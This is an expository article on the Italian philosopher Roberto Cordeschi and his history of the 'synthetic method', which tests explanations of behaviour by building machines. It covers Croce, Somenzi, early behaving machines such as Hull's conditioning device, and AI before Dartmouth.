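# Roberto Cordeschi: Italian historian and philosopher of artificial intelligence

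## Rome: logic, the dispute over Croce, and Vittorio Somenzi

Roberto Cordeschi (1946–2014) was an Italian philosopher and historian of science. He studied the devices, and later the computer programs, that researchers built to find out how animals and people behave and think. He taught at the University of Salerno and then at Sapienza University of Rome, where the page for his 2010 course, *Introduzione alla Filosofia della scienza*, lists him as full professor of philosophy of science. His best-known book, *The Discovery of the Artificial* (2002), begins well before the first computers. In his last decade he also wrote about robot weapons.

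Philosophers of artificial intelligence argue over whether a program that does what a mind does thereby explains the mind. This argument predates the computer. In the first decades of the twentieth century, inventors were building small machines that behaved like animals, and biologists and philosophers were disputing what such machines proved. Cordeschi recovered these episodes and treated them as part of the same debate. Gozzano (2015), surveying the Italian field in *Philosophy of Science in Italy*, describes the "discovery of the artificial" as the discovery of conceptual tools for a theory of the mind. If that is right, the history helps philosophers separate the arguments that depend on digital computers from those that do not.

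### Cybernetics and feedback

Much of Cordeschi's work concerns cybernetics, a field begun in the 1940s that studies control and communication in animals and machines using the same concepts for both. Its main concept is feedback, which a thermostat illustrates. A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the temperature of the room and compares it with the setting. If the room is too cold, the thermostat switches on the boiler, which warms the room and so changes the next measurement. When the measurement reaches 20, the thermostat switches the boiler off. The system's output (heat) returns to it as input (a temperature reading), which it uses to correct its own behaviour.

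The boiler acts on the thermometer and the thermometer acts on the boiler, so the causation is circular. The system also behaves as though it had a goal, since it compensates for an open window or a cold night, yet it consists only of a sensor, a switch and a heater. Purpose had long seemed to distinguish living things from mechanisms. A thermostat does not refute that view, but anyone who holds it must say what kind of purpose a thermostat lacks.

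The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the field its name with his book *Cybernetics* (1948). In *All'ombra di nuove scienze in fiore* (2023), Settimo Termini, a theoretical physicist who joined an Italian cybernetics laboratory at the end of the 1960s, describes the field's ambition as a single theory of information, feedback and complexity, covering every system in which they occur, whatever it is made of. Termini judges that the ambition failed, partly because older disciplines could claim each result once it was found. He gives the example of a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene about what a network of idealised nerve cells can do, which people now remember as a theorem about formal languages, or even as algebra.

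Physicists funded cybernetics in Italy, whereas engineers and mathematicians took the lead in other countries. Termini reports that in 1966 the physics committee of the National Research Council spent 6.1 per cent of its budget on the subject, mainly on groups in Naples, Genoa and Pisa. He does not name Rome among the centres. Rome's contribution was mostly philosophical, and it had to develop in a philosophical culture that had little regard for the sciences.

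### Logic first

Cordeschi came to these questions through logic. The fullest guide to his early years is Cilia's bibliography in *Roberto Cordeschi. Biographical note and list of publications* (2016). Its earliest item is an unpublished report on validity and rejection in Aristotle's logic, which Cilia dates, with a question mark, to 1966. Cordeschi wrote it when he was about twenty, for the history of ancient philosophy at the Institute of Philosophy in Rome. He was almost certainly a student there, but the entry doesn't include a teacher's name.

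The report's subtitle is "the decision problem". In logic, this is the problem of finding a fixed procedure that determines whether any given formula or argument form is valid. Alan Turing defined the Turing machine in 1936 to address this problem for modern predicate logic. About a year after the report, Cordeschi reviewed a collective volume on philosophy and information for the journal *La Cultura*.

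His next publications were mainly editions for Italian readers. In 1972 he brought out Bertrand Russell's book on Leibniz, which derives Leibniz's metaphysics from his logic, and in 1975 the *Elements of Mathematical Logic* by the Soviet mathematician Pyotr Novikov. In 1976 he was one of eight editors of *Introduzione alla logica*, along with the logician Carlo Cellucci, the linguist Tullio De Mauro and the mathematician Lucio Lombardo Radice. He and R. Levi wrote its part on predicates. *Le origini della filosofia analitica del linguaggio in Italia* (Sterpetti 2023) dates the first generation of Italian analytic philosophers of language to the same decade. These philosophers needed modern logic for their work.

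Cordeschi continued to work on logic as he took up other subjects. His Italian edition of N. I. Styazhkin's history of mathematical logic appeared in 1980, followed in 1982 by his paper on the syllogisms of Ramon Llull, the medieval Catalan who tried to generate arguments by combining concepts on turning discs. He was studying artificial intelligence by 1977 at the latest, when he reviewed the Italian translation of Nils Nilsson's textbook on problem solving for a journal of the history of psychology. That year he also began to publish on Benedetto Croce.

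### What Croce held about the sciences

Croce (1866–1952) was, with Giovanni Gentile, the leading figure of Italian neo-idealism, the philosophy that takes reality to be the activity of mind or spirit. His theory of science rests on a distinction between two kinds of concept. Pure concepts, such as beauty, belong to philosophy, and only they give knowledge. The concepts of the natural sciences and mathematics are "pseudo-concepts", convenient groupings or abstractions made for practical ends. Zappoli (2011), in *Materiali per lo studio della teoria della scienza*, reproduces some of the remarks that Croce's critics still hold against him: that the sciences are a cookery book for making useful things, that the entities of physics are shorthand for groups of sensations, and that logicians with their new formal devices resemble travelling salesmen who talk up their wares.

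Psychology suffered most directly, because it claimed subjects that Croce assigned to philosophy. Gustav Fechner, a German pioneer of experimental psychology, showed people ten rectangles of different proportions and asked which they liked best. About two thirds chose the one whose sides were in the golden ratio, or one close to it. Mecacci (2017), in *Croce, Gemelli e l'estetica sperimentale*, recounts that Croce said such work mattered no more than playing patience or collecting stamps. Croce argued that judging something beautiful applies a pure concept, whereas experiments yield only empirical concepts, which serve to classify, so data on people's preferences cannot establish what beauty is. He considered empirical aesthetics, and psychology in general, legitimate only on foundations that philosophy had already laid.

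The psychologist and priest Agostino Gemelli answered in 1915 that enjoying a picture is something that happens in a person, and that psychology is the way to study such things. Mecacci adds that Croce had missed Fechner's purpose, which was to find the conditions of immediate pleasure, not to define the beautiful. This seems the better reply, since Mecacci accepts Croce's distinction but denies that Fechner violated it. Later studies did not confirm Fechner's finding of a general preference for the golden ratio, though they did find that each person has a stable favourite, and Croce's objection does not help in discovering either fact.

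Formal logic met a different obstacle in Croce's *Logic*, which is a theory of the pure concept. He therefore regarded the calculi of Russell and his allies as technique rather than philosophy. The mathematician Federigo Enriques complained in 1911 that Croce was excluding the most interesting questions about thought and life from philosophy, one after another. Gozzano writes that Italian philosophy of science suffered from the scepticism that Croce and Gentile promoted.

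Croce's share of the blame for the damage is still disputed. In November 1992 the philosopher of science Giulio Giorello marked the fortieth anniversary of Croce's death with a full-page attack in the *Corriere della Sera*, blaming Croce's intolerance for poisoning Italian culture from the schools to the media. Zappoli replies point by point, arguing that Croce's view of scientific laws as conventions was close to that of Mach, Poincaré and Duhem, whom nobody calls hostile to science. Giorello partly concedes this. Zappoli also argues that judging a theory of concepts by how much mathematics its author knew confuses two different subjects called logic, one descending from Boole and the other from Kant. In Zappoli's account, the campaign against Croce also had political roots in the years after 1945, when the philosopher Ludovico Geymonat and his school wanted a clean break with the culture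 of the old Italy.

These points defend Croce better against the charge of ignorance than against the charge that he discouraged experimental work. Someone with great authority can hold a respectable theory of scientific concepts and still discourage people from doing experiments. Mecacci makes only the second charge, that the idealists' hostility to experiment did no good to the growth of psychology in Italy. Idealism was also not the only cause of the discipline's weakness. Psychology was already in crisis when the Fascist racial laws of 1938 damaged it further.

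### Cordeschi's papers on Croce, 1977–78

Cordeschi's contribution came fifteen years before Giorello's article. In 1977 he published notes on Croce's conception of the sciences in *Critica marxista*, the theoretical journal of the Italian Communist Party. That year he also published a short piece on Croce's review of Louis Couturat, the French logician who, like Russell, had put logic at the centre of Leibniz's thought. A longer article on neo-idealism and scientific rationality appeared in the *Giornale critico della filosofia italiana* in about 1978. With Luciano Mecacci, a historian of psychology, he wrote two studies of Croce and Francesco De Sarlo, the philosopher who ran a psychology laboratory in Florence. The second, "Psychology as an autonomous science", dates from 1978.

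The word "autonomous" matters here because De Sarlo did not simply champion the laboratory. The review *Francesco De Sarlo, I dati della esperienza psichica* (1904), in Croce's journal *La Critica*, credits him with the thesis that empirical psychology, as English empiricism, the German laboratories and evolutionary biology had shaped it, was no longer a philosophical science and could not serve as the basis for the sciences of spirit. The reviewer was glad to see an Italian devote so learned a book to the subject. An idealist could take the thesis to mean that psychology contributes nothing to understanding the mind proper, while an experimenter could take it to mean that psychologists no longer need philosophers' permission.

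Cilia lists only the titles of these papers, which are weak evidence of Cordeschi's objection to Croce. Cordeschi's later work is better evidence. Croce denied that a scientific construction could be knowledge of the mind, whereas Cordeschi, in Gozzano's summary, argued that early artificial intelligence programs were theories of how human cognition works. The two claims are incompatible, so anyone defending the second in an Italian philosophy department of the 1970s had good reason to address the first. Politics may also have been a motive, given the journal that published one of the papers. But the choice of Couturat and De Sarlo suggests a narrower interest in logic and psychology, the two disciplines Cordeschi was about to bring together.

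### Somenzi and *La filosofia degli automi*

Vittorio Somenzi (1918–2003) was the philosopher in Rome who had already brought those disciplines into contact with machines. He was a physicist who, according to the cultural magazine Doppiozero, took part in the Resistance, taught philosophy of science in Rome, and co-founded the Scuola Operativa Italiana with Silvio Ceccato and Giuseppe Vaccarino.

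Somenzi started from the operationalism of the American physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that the meaning of a scientific concept lies in the operations by which people apply it, so length, for example, is what one gets by measuring in a specified way. Gozzano explains that, for Somenzi, science does not exist apart from procedures and interventions on the things under study. On this view, philosophers have more reason than scientists to worry about whether a theory's entities "really" exist, and they should not pass off their own conclusions as what science has shown.

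An operationalist studying the mind asks what a thinker does and how one would check, which makes a machine a reasonable thing to experiment on. Someone who asks instead what thinking is in itself may well decide in advance that no machine could do it. Turing had taken an approach much like the operationalist's in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a questioner could tell a machine from a person by its answers.

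Somenzi brought Turing's essay to Italian readers in 1965, in an anthology called *La filosofia degli automi* ("The philosophy of automata"). A bookseller's entry, Maremagnum's *La filosofia degli automi*, lists the first edition as the third volume of a scientific series published by Paolo Boringhieri of Turin, with Somenzi as sole editor. Its authors included Turing, Wiener, John von Neumann, Claude Shannon, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and the physiologist Charles Sherrington. After Somenzi's introduction, the anthology covers the physical basis of thought, computers and automata, machine intelligence, the comparison of computer and brain, self-reproducing automata, and science and society. The appendices cover Charles Babbage's calculating machines and "The Book of the Machines", the chapters of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in which machines evolve.

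The inexpensive volume included physiologists and philosophers alongside engineers, so the reader had to treat mind, brain and machine as a single subject. Its date is curious because the word "cybernetics" was by then losing its appeal in the United States. Termini notes that the English version of a Soviet journal changed its title there from *Problems of Cybernetics* to *Problems of System Science* in 1964. In Italy, however, the institutions of cybernetics were still growing.

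Cordeschi was nineteen at most when the anthology appeared and had no part in it. He had become co-editor by 1994, when Bollati Boringhieri published *La filosofia degli automi* with the subtitle "Origins of artificial intelligence". Cilia also lists an essay by Cordeschi in that edition, on mechanistic inquiries into the mind from cybernetics to artificial intelligence (pages 15 to 52). The new subtitle presented work by Turing and von Neumann as the beginning of an established field, whereas in 1965 they had been recent authors with a programme to recommend.

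The documents support Cordeschi's intellectual debt to Somenzi but do not establish whether he was formally Somenzi's student. Gozzano counts him among Somenzi's most important "followers", a word that could mean either a pupil or an intellectual heir. Both men worked in Rome, and Cordeschi was there as a young man, but this does not show who taught him. Their joint publications in Cilia's list begin only with the 1994 anthology, when Cordeschi was in his late forties.

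### The circle at work

Somenzi's naturalism, the view that mind and culture are part of nature and should be explained by the same means, drew on evolution as well as cybernetics. In 1973 he edited *L'evoluzionismo*, an anthology that runs from Lamarck and Darwin to Haeckel, according to Wellcome Collection's library record *Vittorio Somenzi*. The idea of adaptation links the two fields. An animal that keeps its body temperature steady, a species that changes with its surroundings and a machine that corrects its own errors all seem to adjust to an environment, though "adaptation" may not mean the same thing in each case.

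A group of younger scholars took up that question in *Evoluzione e modelli* (1984), which Cordeschi edited with Barbara Continenza, Elena Gagliasso, A. Ludovico and Massimo Stanzione. According to its subtitle, the book is a study of the concept of adaptation in theories of biological, cultural and artificial systems. Cordeschi's chapter, about a hundred pages long, discussed critical aspects and methodological problems of the theory of human information processing, which sought to explain thought as the manipulation of symbols. He had earlier studied the history of Italian resistance to a science of mind, and was now asking whether one such science was sound. In 1988 he and Continenza also published a paper on whether biological species are individuals or natural kinds.

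Somenzi and Cordeschi wrote together on the same theme. Somenzi had been secretary of the Italian Philosophical Society when its board, elected in 1965, chose man and machines as the subject of its next national congress. Three decades later Cordeschi took part in a conference that looked back on the intervening years. Enrico Berti, a historian of ancient philosophy, said there that philosophers no longer bothered to assert man's superiority to the machine and preferred to use machines for teaching and research (L'Unità, 1997). Somenzi and Cordeschi's "Naturale e artificiale" appeared in 2000 in *L'uomo e la macchina: trent'anni dopo*, probably the conference proceedings. A second joint paper, on "adaptation" and "selection" in non-living nature and in artefacts, came out in 2008, five years after Somenzi's death. Its title puts both words in quotation marks, which suggests that the two men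 still thought it open whether these biological terms apply literally to non-living things.

In 2011 Continenza, Cordeschi, Gagliasso and Stanzione, joined by Gilberto Corbellini and Carmela Morabito, published an anthology of Somenzi's writings with recollections of him. Cordeschi and Corbellini wrote a chapter on why his thinking about nature, machines, brain and knowledge was still current. The same six people formed the scientific committee of a conference on his legacy at Villa Mirafiori in Rome on 13 and 14 December 2013. Its programme, Sapienza Università di Roma's *Naturale e Artificiale* (2013), has the same title as the joint paper of 2000. In it the organisers wrote that the conference was not meant purely as a celebration. They also wrote that Somenzi connected physics, biology and the study of machines, often through friends outside the university, at a time when this was not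 yet the normal science it now seems to be.

The first day was mostly about biology and evolution. Cordeschi spoke on the second morning, on cybernetics, artificial intelligence and cognitive science, just before the psychologist Bruno Bara. He died in 2014, and the department held a study day in his own memory in February 2016. The programme, Sapienza Università di Roma's *Macchine e modelli* (2016), lists speakers including Cellucci from the logic textbook, Mecacci from the papers on Croce, and Continenza and Stanzione from the volume on adaptation.

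## Salerno: the machines built before cybernetics, 1984–2002

Cordeschi published most of his research on forgotten machines between 1984 and 2002, and he taught at the University of Salerno for at least the last eleven of those years. *The Discovery of the Artificial. Some Protocybernetic Developments 1930-1940* (Cordeschi, 1991) lists his address as Salerno's Institute of Philosophy, which is the earliest dated evidence of the post. The publisher still gave Salerno as his university when his book *The Discovery of the Artificial* (2002) came out in July 2002.

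Salerno is near Naples, where the physicist Eduardo Caianiello had founded a school of cybernetics. In *Morte di un cibernetico napoletano*, Lieto (2025) calls Giuseppe Trautteur the last great figure of that school and recalls meeting him through Cordeschi and the philosopher Marcello Frixione during their years in Salerno. Trautteur commented on a draft of the 1991 paper. In 1999 he, Cordeschi and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science in Naples, published a chapter on the notion of a loop in the study of consciousness.

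Tamburrini is Cordeschi's most frequent co-author in Cilia's bibliography. They wrote an article on models of mental life in 1997 and a chapter on the history and ideas of artificial intelligence for a 2001 handbook for communication students, which Cordeschi edited with Ernesto Burattini. Frixione's joint papers with Cordeschi, on computationalism (the thesis that mental processes are computations) and on concepts, appeared from 2006 onwards.

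### An older method

The 1991 paper began as a talk in Lugano in October 1990. Historians usually date cybernetics from 1943, as Cordeschi's *Steps toward the synthetic method* (2008) notes. Cordeschi argued that in the 1930s psychologists and engineers were already explaining behaviour by building machines, and that they held most of the assumptions later found in artificial intelligence.

He extended the argument in *La scoperta dell'artificiale* (1998), whose subtitle refers to psychology, philosophy and machines "around" cybernetics. The subtitle of the 2002 English edition, *The Discovery of the Artificial*, changed this to "before and beyond cybernetics", though the book's PhilArchive record describes it simply as a translation. Its seven chapters begin with "Chemical machines and action systems" and end with "The many forms of the artificial", followed by a list of machines. Cordeschi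 used little-known or unpublished texts to reconstruct some of these projects, which no historian had studied before.

They share the synthetic method, which tests an explanation of behaviour by building a machine or program on its principles. A researcher proposes a mechanism for some behaviour, such as learning to avoid dead ends, and builds a device that works by that mechanism, in whatever materials are convenient. The researcher then exposes the device to conditions like those the animal faces and compares its performance with the animal's. If the device succeeds, the mechanism is at least capable of producing the behaviour; otherwise, either the mechanism is wrong or the builder has implemented it badly.

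Thomas Ross, an American expert in electrical engineering, described this procedure almost completely in 1935. He proposed building machines based on rival psychological hypotheses and comparing their behaviour with that of intelligent creatures. He was looking for "analogies which will work", and said explicitly that he did not mean to copy nerve, brain or muscle.

Cordeschi listed five assumptions behind this way of working. The first is that mental processes do not depend on the material that carries them out. The second is that a working model shows that the processes a theory postulates are sufficient, so no non-natural cause is needed. The third is that the principles that explain simple behaviour also explain higher behaviour. The fourth is that an organism knows the world through internal representations. The fifth is that an observer may describe a machine in mental terms, at least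 to predict and control it. Cordeschi took these assumptions from artificial intelligence as a science of mind and looked for them in the earlier period. This is risky, because a historian who starts from the later doctrine will tend to find it, and Cordeschi attached several reservations to his results.

### The electric dog

In 1912 two American radio-control specialists, John Hammond Jr. and Benjamin Miessner, designed a small wheeled vehicle that steered itself towards light. Miessner built it and two years later presented it in the *Purdue Engineering Review* as the "electric dog", according to a passage by Cordeschi and Tamburrini reproduced on the web page *Electric Dog* (2007).

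The vehicle had two selenium cells at the front. Selenium conducts electricity better when light falls on it. If someone holds a lamp to the left of the vehicle, the left cell receives more light than the right one, and the difference operates a steering mechanism that turns the vehicle left. Once the lamp is directly ahead, both cells receive equal light and the vehicle runs straight. If the lamp moves to the right, the vehicle turns right in the same way.

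The German-born physiologist Jacques Loeb had already given much the same explanation of why moths fly to lamps. In his theory of tropisms, light that strikes one side of a symmetrical animal more strongly makes the muscles on its two sides work unequally, and the animal turns until both sides receive the same amount of light. The moth therefore does not have to want the light or know where it is. Datteri (2019), in *The Epistemic Roles of Automata from Cybernetics to Contemporary Robotics*, reports that Loeb's work inspired the dog and that Loeb cited the dog as support for mechanistic explanations of such behaviour.

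The dog supports one part of Loeb's position. It moved towards a goal using two cells and a steering gear, which challenged the view that such movement requires a mind or a vital force. But it could not show that moths work this way, and more than one design could explain even the dog's own behaviour. Datteri describes a steering mechanism, while the website *a cybernetic zoo* supposes that each cell powered the motor on the opposite side. Either arrangement would turn the vehicle towards the lamp. The dog provides almost no evidence for the broader view, which the website attributes to Loeb, that tropisms are the basis of all animal and human behaviour.

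Datteri describes the machines of this period as built mainly to provoke thought about animals and mechanisms, with no practical use. This fits Hull's machines better than the dog, whose designers worked on radio-controlled torpedoes. The dog also had no memory and responded to a given pattern of light in the same way every time. It therefore did not answer the objection of William McDougall, the leading opponent of mechanism in psychology, that no machine could change its behaviour on the basis of memory.

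### Hull's conditioning machine

Clark Hull, an American psychologist who had studied logic and engineering, took up that challenge. He had already built a machine that drew the conclusions of syllogisms, and by 1926 he was planning one for higher mental functions. He got a workable design through a chance meeting with a young chemist, H. D. Baernstein, and the two announced it in *Science* in 1929 and described it fully in 1931. Hull later called this line of work the "robot approach".

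The machine reproduced Ivan Pavlov's conditioned reflex. A dog salivates when it gets food but not when it hears a bell. If the bell regularly comes just before the food, the dog begins to salivate at the bell alone. In the machine, a lamp stands for salivation, one push button for food, and two others for neutral stimuli such as a bell and a light.

The memory consists of U-shaped tubes containing mercury and toluene, a liquid that expands when heated. A heating wire surrounds each tube. When the toluene warms up it pushes the mercury higher until the mercury closes an electrical contact, and when the toluene cools the mercury drops and the contact opens. Because heating and cooling take time, a tube stays switched on for a while after the current to its heater stops. Cordeschi explains the conditioning with a simplified circuit that has two such tubes:

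1. Before training, the food button lights the lamp and the bell button does not.
2. The operator holds down the bell button for a couple of seconds. Current heats the first tube, and its mercury rises and closes a contact.
3. The operator presses the food button. This lights the lamp directly, and it also sends current through the closed contact in the first tube to the heater of the second tube.
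4. The second tube warms up, and its mercury rises until it touches a wire coming from the bell button. This completes a path from the bell button to the lamp.
5. The operator presses the bell button alone, and the lamp lights.

The first tube briefly keeps a trace of the bell. If nobody has pressed the bell button recently, the first tube's contact is open and the food button cannot heat the second tube, so the two stimuli must come close together in time, as they do in Pavlov's experiments. The second tube holds the association and loses it when it cools. McDougall had objected on principle, and the machine is a counterexample to his objection for this simple kind of memory.

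Cordeschi also found a flaw in the machine. Hull wanted it to show "redintegration", in which an animal trained on a group of stimuli together later responds to each of them separately. If the operator presses the bell and light buttons together during training, and then the food button, either of the first two buttons will later light the lamp on its own, as Hull's principle apparently requires. But the light button would have worked even if it had been left out of the training, because the mercury rising in the second tube reaches the wire from the bell button first and then the wire from the light button. Pavlov had a different principle for that result, "irradiation", the spread of a response to stimuli that were never part of the training. The lamp's behaviour therefore fits both principles, and the machine provides no way to distinguish them.

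Hull's next machine, which he built with the electrical engineer Robert Krueger, replaced the tubes with storage cells that charge when the operator presses the stimulus buttons. Training on two stimuli charges a cell for each. Pressing either button then lights the lamp with the same brightness, and pressing both makes it brighter. Cordeschi considers this a better parallel of redintegration, although some current still leaks to the other cell, so a tendency to irradiation remains.

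### From reflexes to purpose

Hull thought that the principles he used to explain salivation also explained trial-and-error learning. In 1930 he worked out on paper how a hypothetical organism would learn to choose the one useful response among three. The useful response starts as the weakest. Each failure weakens the response that produced it, each success strengthens the useful one, and weakened responses partly recover between rounds.

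In 1935 the psychologist Douglas Ellson built this organism out of three electromagnets placed around a hanging iron pendulum. The strongest magnet attracted the pendulum first, and an automatic device then changed the magnets' strengths according to success or failure. In the tables that Cordeschi reprints, both Ellson's machine and Hull's organism need six trials to reach the goal in the first round, then four, then two, then one. Cordeschi suggests that this may be the first detailed match between intelligent performance in an organism and in an artificial model. But because the organism existed only in Hull's calculations, the match shows that Ellson translated the theory faithfully into magnets. It doesn't show whether a rat would have produced the same figures.

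Hull himself did not think such machines displayed purpose in the full sense, which involves a plan. To explain planning, he supposed that an organism that has repeatedly met a sequence of events carries a copy of it, a "subjective parallel" to the world. Some of its responses then no longer act on the environment and only trigger the next response internally. This lets the organism run through the sequence ahead of events, skip the intermediate steps, and avoid a painful stimulus before it arrives. Hull believed that engineers could build a "psychic machine" on this principle. In 1930 he wrote in his notebook that he expected to "keep well ahead of the pack", but by the middle of the decade he had given up his plans for such machines, and he gives no reason in his published notebooks.

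### What a working machine proves

Hull and Ross implicitly disagreed about what a successful machine would prove. According to Cordeschi, Hull held in a 1937 paper that his theory would be proved true if models built to satisfy its postulates behaved exactly as the postulates predicted. Ross wrote a year later that a machine that learns shows only that a machine can learn. Many quite different mechanical devices produce the same result, so the builder cannot infer that an animal contains the same device as the machine.

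Ross was right, as his own machine shows. In 1935 he and the psychologist Stevenson Smith completed a motorised three-wheeled device that ran along a track with twelve forks, each with one dead end. On its first run it entered every dead end and backed out. A rotating disk recorded the result at each fork by raising or lowering one of twelve tabs, and on the second run the device made no mistakes. Cordeschi remarks on this "non-animal" perfection. Animals learn a maze gradually and with relapses, whereas the disk recorded it in a single pass, so the device refutes the claim that no machine could learn a maze but does little to support any particular theory of how animals learn one.

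A machine's success therefore supports a theory to the extent that machines built on rival theories would have behaved differently. Baernstein and Hull's lamp fails this test for redintegration, and Krueger's does better. Errors, learning speed and behaviour in new conditions are usually more informative than the final performance, because a builder can achieve that performance in many ways. The builder's purpose also matters. In 1930 A. Walton described a conditioning device, meant mainly for demonstrations in introductory psychology courses, that successfully imitated the reflex but tested no hypothesis about it.

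A robot's failure can teach more than its success. Datteri describes RoboLobster, an underwater robot that Frank Grasso and colleagues built to test the simple hypothesis that lobsters find food by comparing the concentration of chemicals at their two antennae and always turning towards the stronger side. The electric dog followed the same rule, but with light instead of smell. RoboLobster often failed to reach the source, especially when it started far away. After checks to exclude other explanations, Grasso's team concluded that the rule was too simple to guide a lobster. The checks were necessary because a robot can also fail through bad sensors or an unfaithful design. If the checks were sound, the failure eliminated the theory, whereas a success would have left it as one candidate among several.

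### How far Hull and Ross anticipated artificial intelligence

Cordeschi used the word "forerunner" more carefully than his title suggests. He wrote that "artificial" meant "inorganic" in the 1930s and came to mean "computational" only later. Classical artificial intelligence treats representations as the content of symbols, and the physical symbols act as causes. Hull's representations were themselves causes, internal stimuli that set off responses. Cordeschi also conceded that, without a closer definition, Hull's "subjective parallel" might be no more than the chain of reflexes that the behaviourist John Watson had already described, in which each movement triggers the next.

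He made a similar reservation about feedback. What Ross's device recorded at a fork affected only its next run, whereas a thermostat corrects what it is doing now. Cordeschi took this distinction from the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, who thought the cybernetic idea much deeper than learning from the results of past actions. Cordeschi also conceded that Hull's machines never went beyond simple conditioning, whatever Hull foresaw.

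These concessions don't undermine the main thesis, because it concerns a method, which Ross stated explicitly in 1935. Cordeschi also had some evidence that Ross influenced later cyberneticians. W. Ross Ashby and W. Grey Walter, both British cyberneticians, mentioned Ross's machines, and Grey Walter regarded Ross as his precursor in building synthetic animals.

A closer link is Kenneth Craik, a British psychologist who died in 1945 at 31 and is famous for his hypothesis that organisms carry a model of reality that lets them anticipate events. Cordeschi devoted papers to him in 1984 and 1986. He stressed that Craik knew Hull's robot approach and wanted to pursue it "even more unswervingly", which Craik's admirers in cognitive science had mostly overlooked. Craik distinguished the analytic study of the nervous system from the synthetic study of artificial models. McDougall had asked how a future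 goal could cause a present action, and Craik answered that a feedback machine acts on the present difference between its state and its goal, so nothing in the future has to cause the action. The early cyberneticians made the same argument, and Craik had arrived at it from Hull's psychology as well as from the new engineering of automatic control.

### Reception

The 1991 paper reached a wider readership in 2000, when Routledge reprinted it in a collection on artificial intelligence. *Roberto Cordeschi* (Burattini, 2003) is a three-page review of the English book in *AI & Society*, the journal that first published the 1991 paper. Burattini was reviewing a collaborator's work, since he had edited the 2001 handbook with Cordeschi.

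Later discussion has concentrated on the synthetic method. Datteri and Laudisa (2016), in *Large-scale simulations of brain mechanisms*, argue that projects to simulate whole brain circuits have aims in neuroscience that go beyond this method. Cordeschi had assigned a book by the two philosophers for his 2011–12 course, *Filosofia della Scienza Cognitiva*. One use of simulation outside the method is prediction. The synthetic method tests a theory against behaviour the researcher already knows, but a researcher can also assume the theory is correct and run the machine to learn about behaviour nobody has observed. Datteri's example is Madeleine, a swimming robot that John Long's group built to study the plesiosaur, an extinct marine reptile. With four flippers the robot went about as fast as with two and used more energy, but it accelerated better, and the researchers inferred that the same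 held for the animal. Nobody can watch a plesiosaur swim to check this, so the inference depends on how good the theory behind the robot is.

Datteri and Laudisa also distinguish five things people may mean by calling a brain simulation biologically accurate. It may describe very low levels of mechanism, contain an enormous number of neurons, produce a rich repertoire of behaviour, use complicated models of the single neuron, or embody the best available theories of the brain. A simulation can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the others. For example, it may contain a billion neurons but model each one crudely. Ross would have considered most of these aims irrelevant, because he wanted to know what kind of function connects stimulus and response, and deliberately ignored the tissue. His position is reasonable for a psychologist, but less so for a neuroscientist who wants to know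 what a particular change in the tissue does.

In the memorial issue of the journal *Paradigmi*, Santucci, Cilia and Pezzulo assess simulation in cognitive science more generally. According to Paradigmi's *Sommari/Abstracts* (2015), they find that it works best when it yields predictions for experiments or brings together phenomena that researchers usually study separately. They add that its status as evidence is still disputed, especially in robotics.

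The most ambitious recent use of Cordeschi's thesis is Gagliardi (2025), *The Discovery of the Artificial and the Use of Synthetic Method*, a Cognitive Science Society proceedings paper dedicated to his memory. Gagliardi argues that physicists made the same discovery in the 1920s with the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of elements that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. Physicists do not claim that iron consists of such a grid, just as Hull did not claim that dogs contain mercury tubes. Gagliardi adds that psychologists have no reason to envy physicists for their equations, because exact formulas for the Ising model exist only for simple cases and physicists must simulate the rest.

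The comparison works well for abstraction, since both kinds of model leave out what the real thing is made of, but less well for building. Ernst Ising solved the one-dimensional version with pen and paper in 1925, using the analytical procedure that Gagliardi contrasts with the synthetic method. The proof Gagliardi cites also concerns how hard it is to compute the model's lowest-energy state, and a computer simulation that had to find that state exactly would face the same difficulty.

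## Sapienza: the origins of AI and the science of mind, 2002–2014

Cordeschi moved from Salerno to Sapienza some time between July 2002 and May 2007. *AI Turns Fifty* (Cordeschi, 2007), which was in circulation by May 2007, gives his address as Sapienza's Department of Philosophical and Epistemological Research. He was a full professor there, and in 2011–12 he taught a master's course on the philosophy of cognitive science. The course page, Sapienza University of Rome's *Filosofia della scienza*, lists its main topics as the nature of explanation and computational modelling, which are also the subjects of most of his papers on the mind from these years.

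### Before Dartmouth

Artificial intelligence got its name from a proposal dated 31 August 1955, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon planned a meeting at Dartmouth College for the following summer. Historians treat that meeting as the official birth of the field. Cordeschi's *AI Turns Fifty*, which began as a 2005 talk in Milan, argues that several of the field's later disputes began before it. His evidence comes from early programs and from the transcripts of two symposia that American radio engineers held in March 1955 and March 1956.

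One dispute was over whether a computer can decide anything. The argument that it can rested on the conditional branch. In this kind of instruction, the machine compares two numbers in its memory and goes on to the next instruction if the first is larger, but otherwise jumps to a different one, so what it does next depends on what it has already found. Shannon wrote in 1950 that such instructions let a machine choose between procedures, and that it could work by trial and error towards answers that were good but not the best possible.

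Anthony Oettinger used conditional branches in 1952 to write a program that learned. His Shopping Program ran on EDSAC, a computer that Maurice Wilkes's group had built in Cambridge, and it simulated a child sent out to buy things. When asked for an article, the program visited shops at random until it found one that stocked it, then stored the shop's location. The next time it was asked for that article, it went straight there. It also recorded other goods it came across while searching, which Oettinger called its "curiosity", so it could sometimes go directly to the right shop for an article that nobody had requested before.

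This is learning by rote. Oettinger still argued that his programs could pass "restricted versions" of Turing's test. Cordeschi thinks Oettinger was the first to use the test to judge a single program on a narrow task, as AI researchers later did. Wilkes wanted a program that could learn any subject its programmer chose. He also warned in 1953 that words like "decision" might be only metaphors when applied to branching instructions. The Shopping Program partly supports both men, since its behaviour improves with experience, but the improvement comes entirely from a list of shops and their stock.

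At the 1955 symposium, Oettinger distinguished two reasons for simulating the brain. Engineers want a machine that does useful intellectual work, and need not copy nature any more than aircraft designers copied birds, while scientists want to test a hypothesis about how the brain works. Rochester, who worked at IBM, presented a simulation of the scientific kind. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that neurons that are repeatedly active together become strongly connected and form groups, called "cell assemblies", that underlie learning and concepts. Rochester's team programmed an IBM 701 to simulate neurons that followed Hebb's rule, but no assemblies formed. After Peter Milner, one of Hebb's students, modified the theory, the team simulated 63 neurons, each connected to about eight others, with better results. They later succeeded with 512 neurons on a faster machine.

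Rochester drew the same lesson about success and failure as RoboLobster's builders did decades later. The simulation also revealed a gap hidden in Hebb's verbal account, because a programmer has to specify everything the neurons do.

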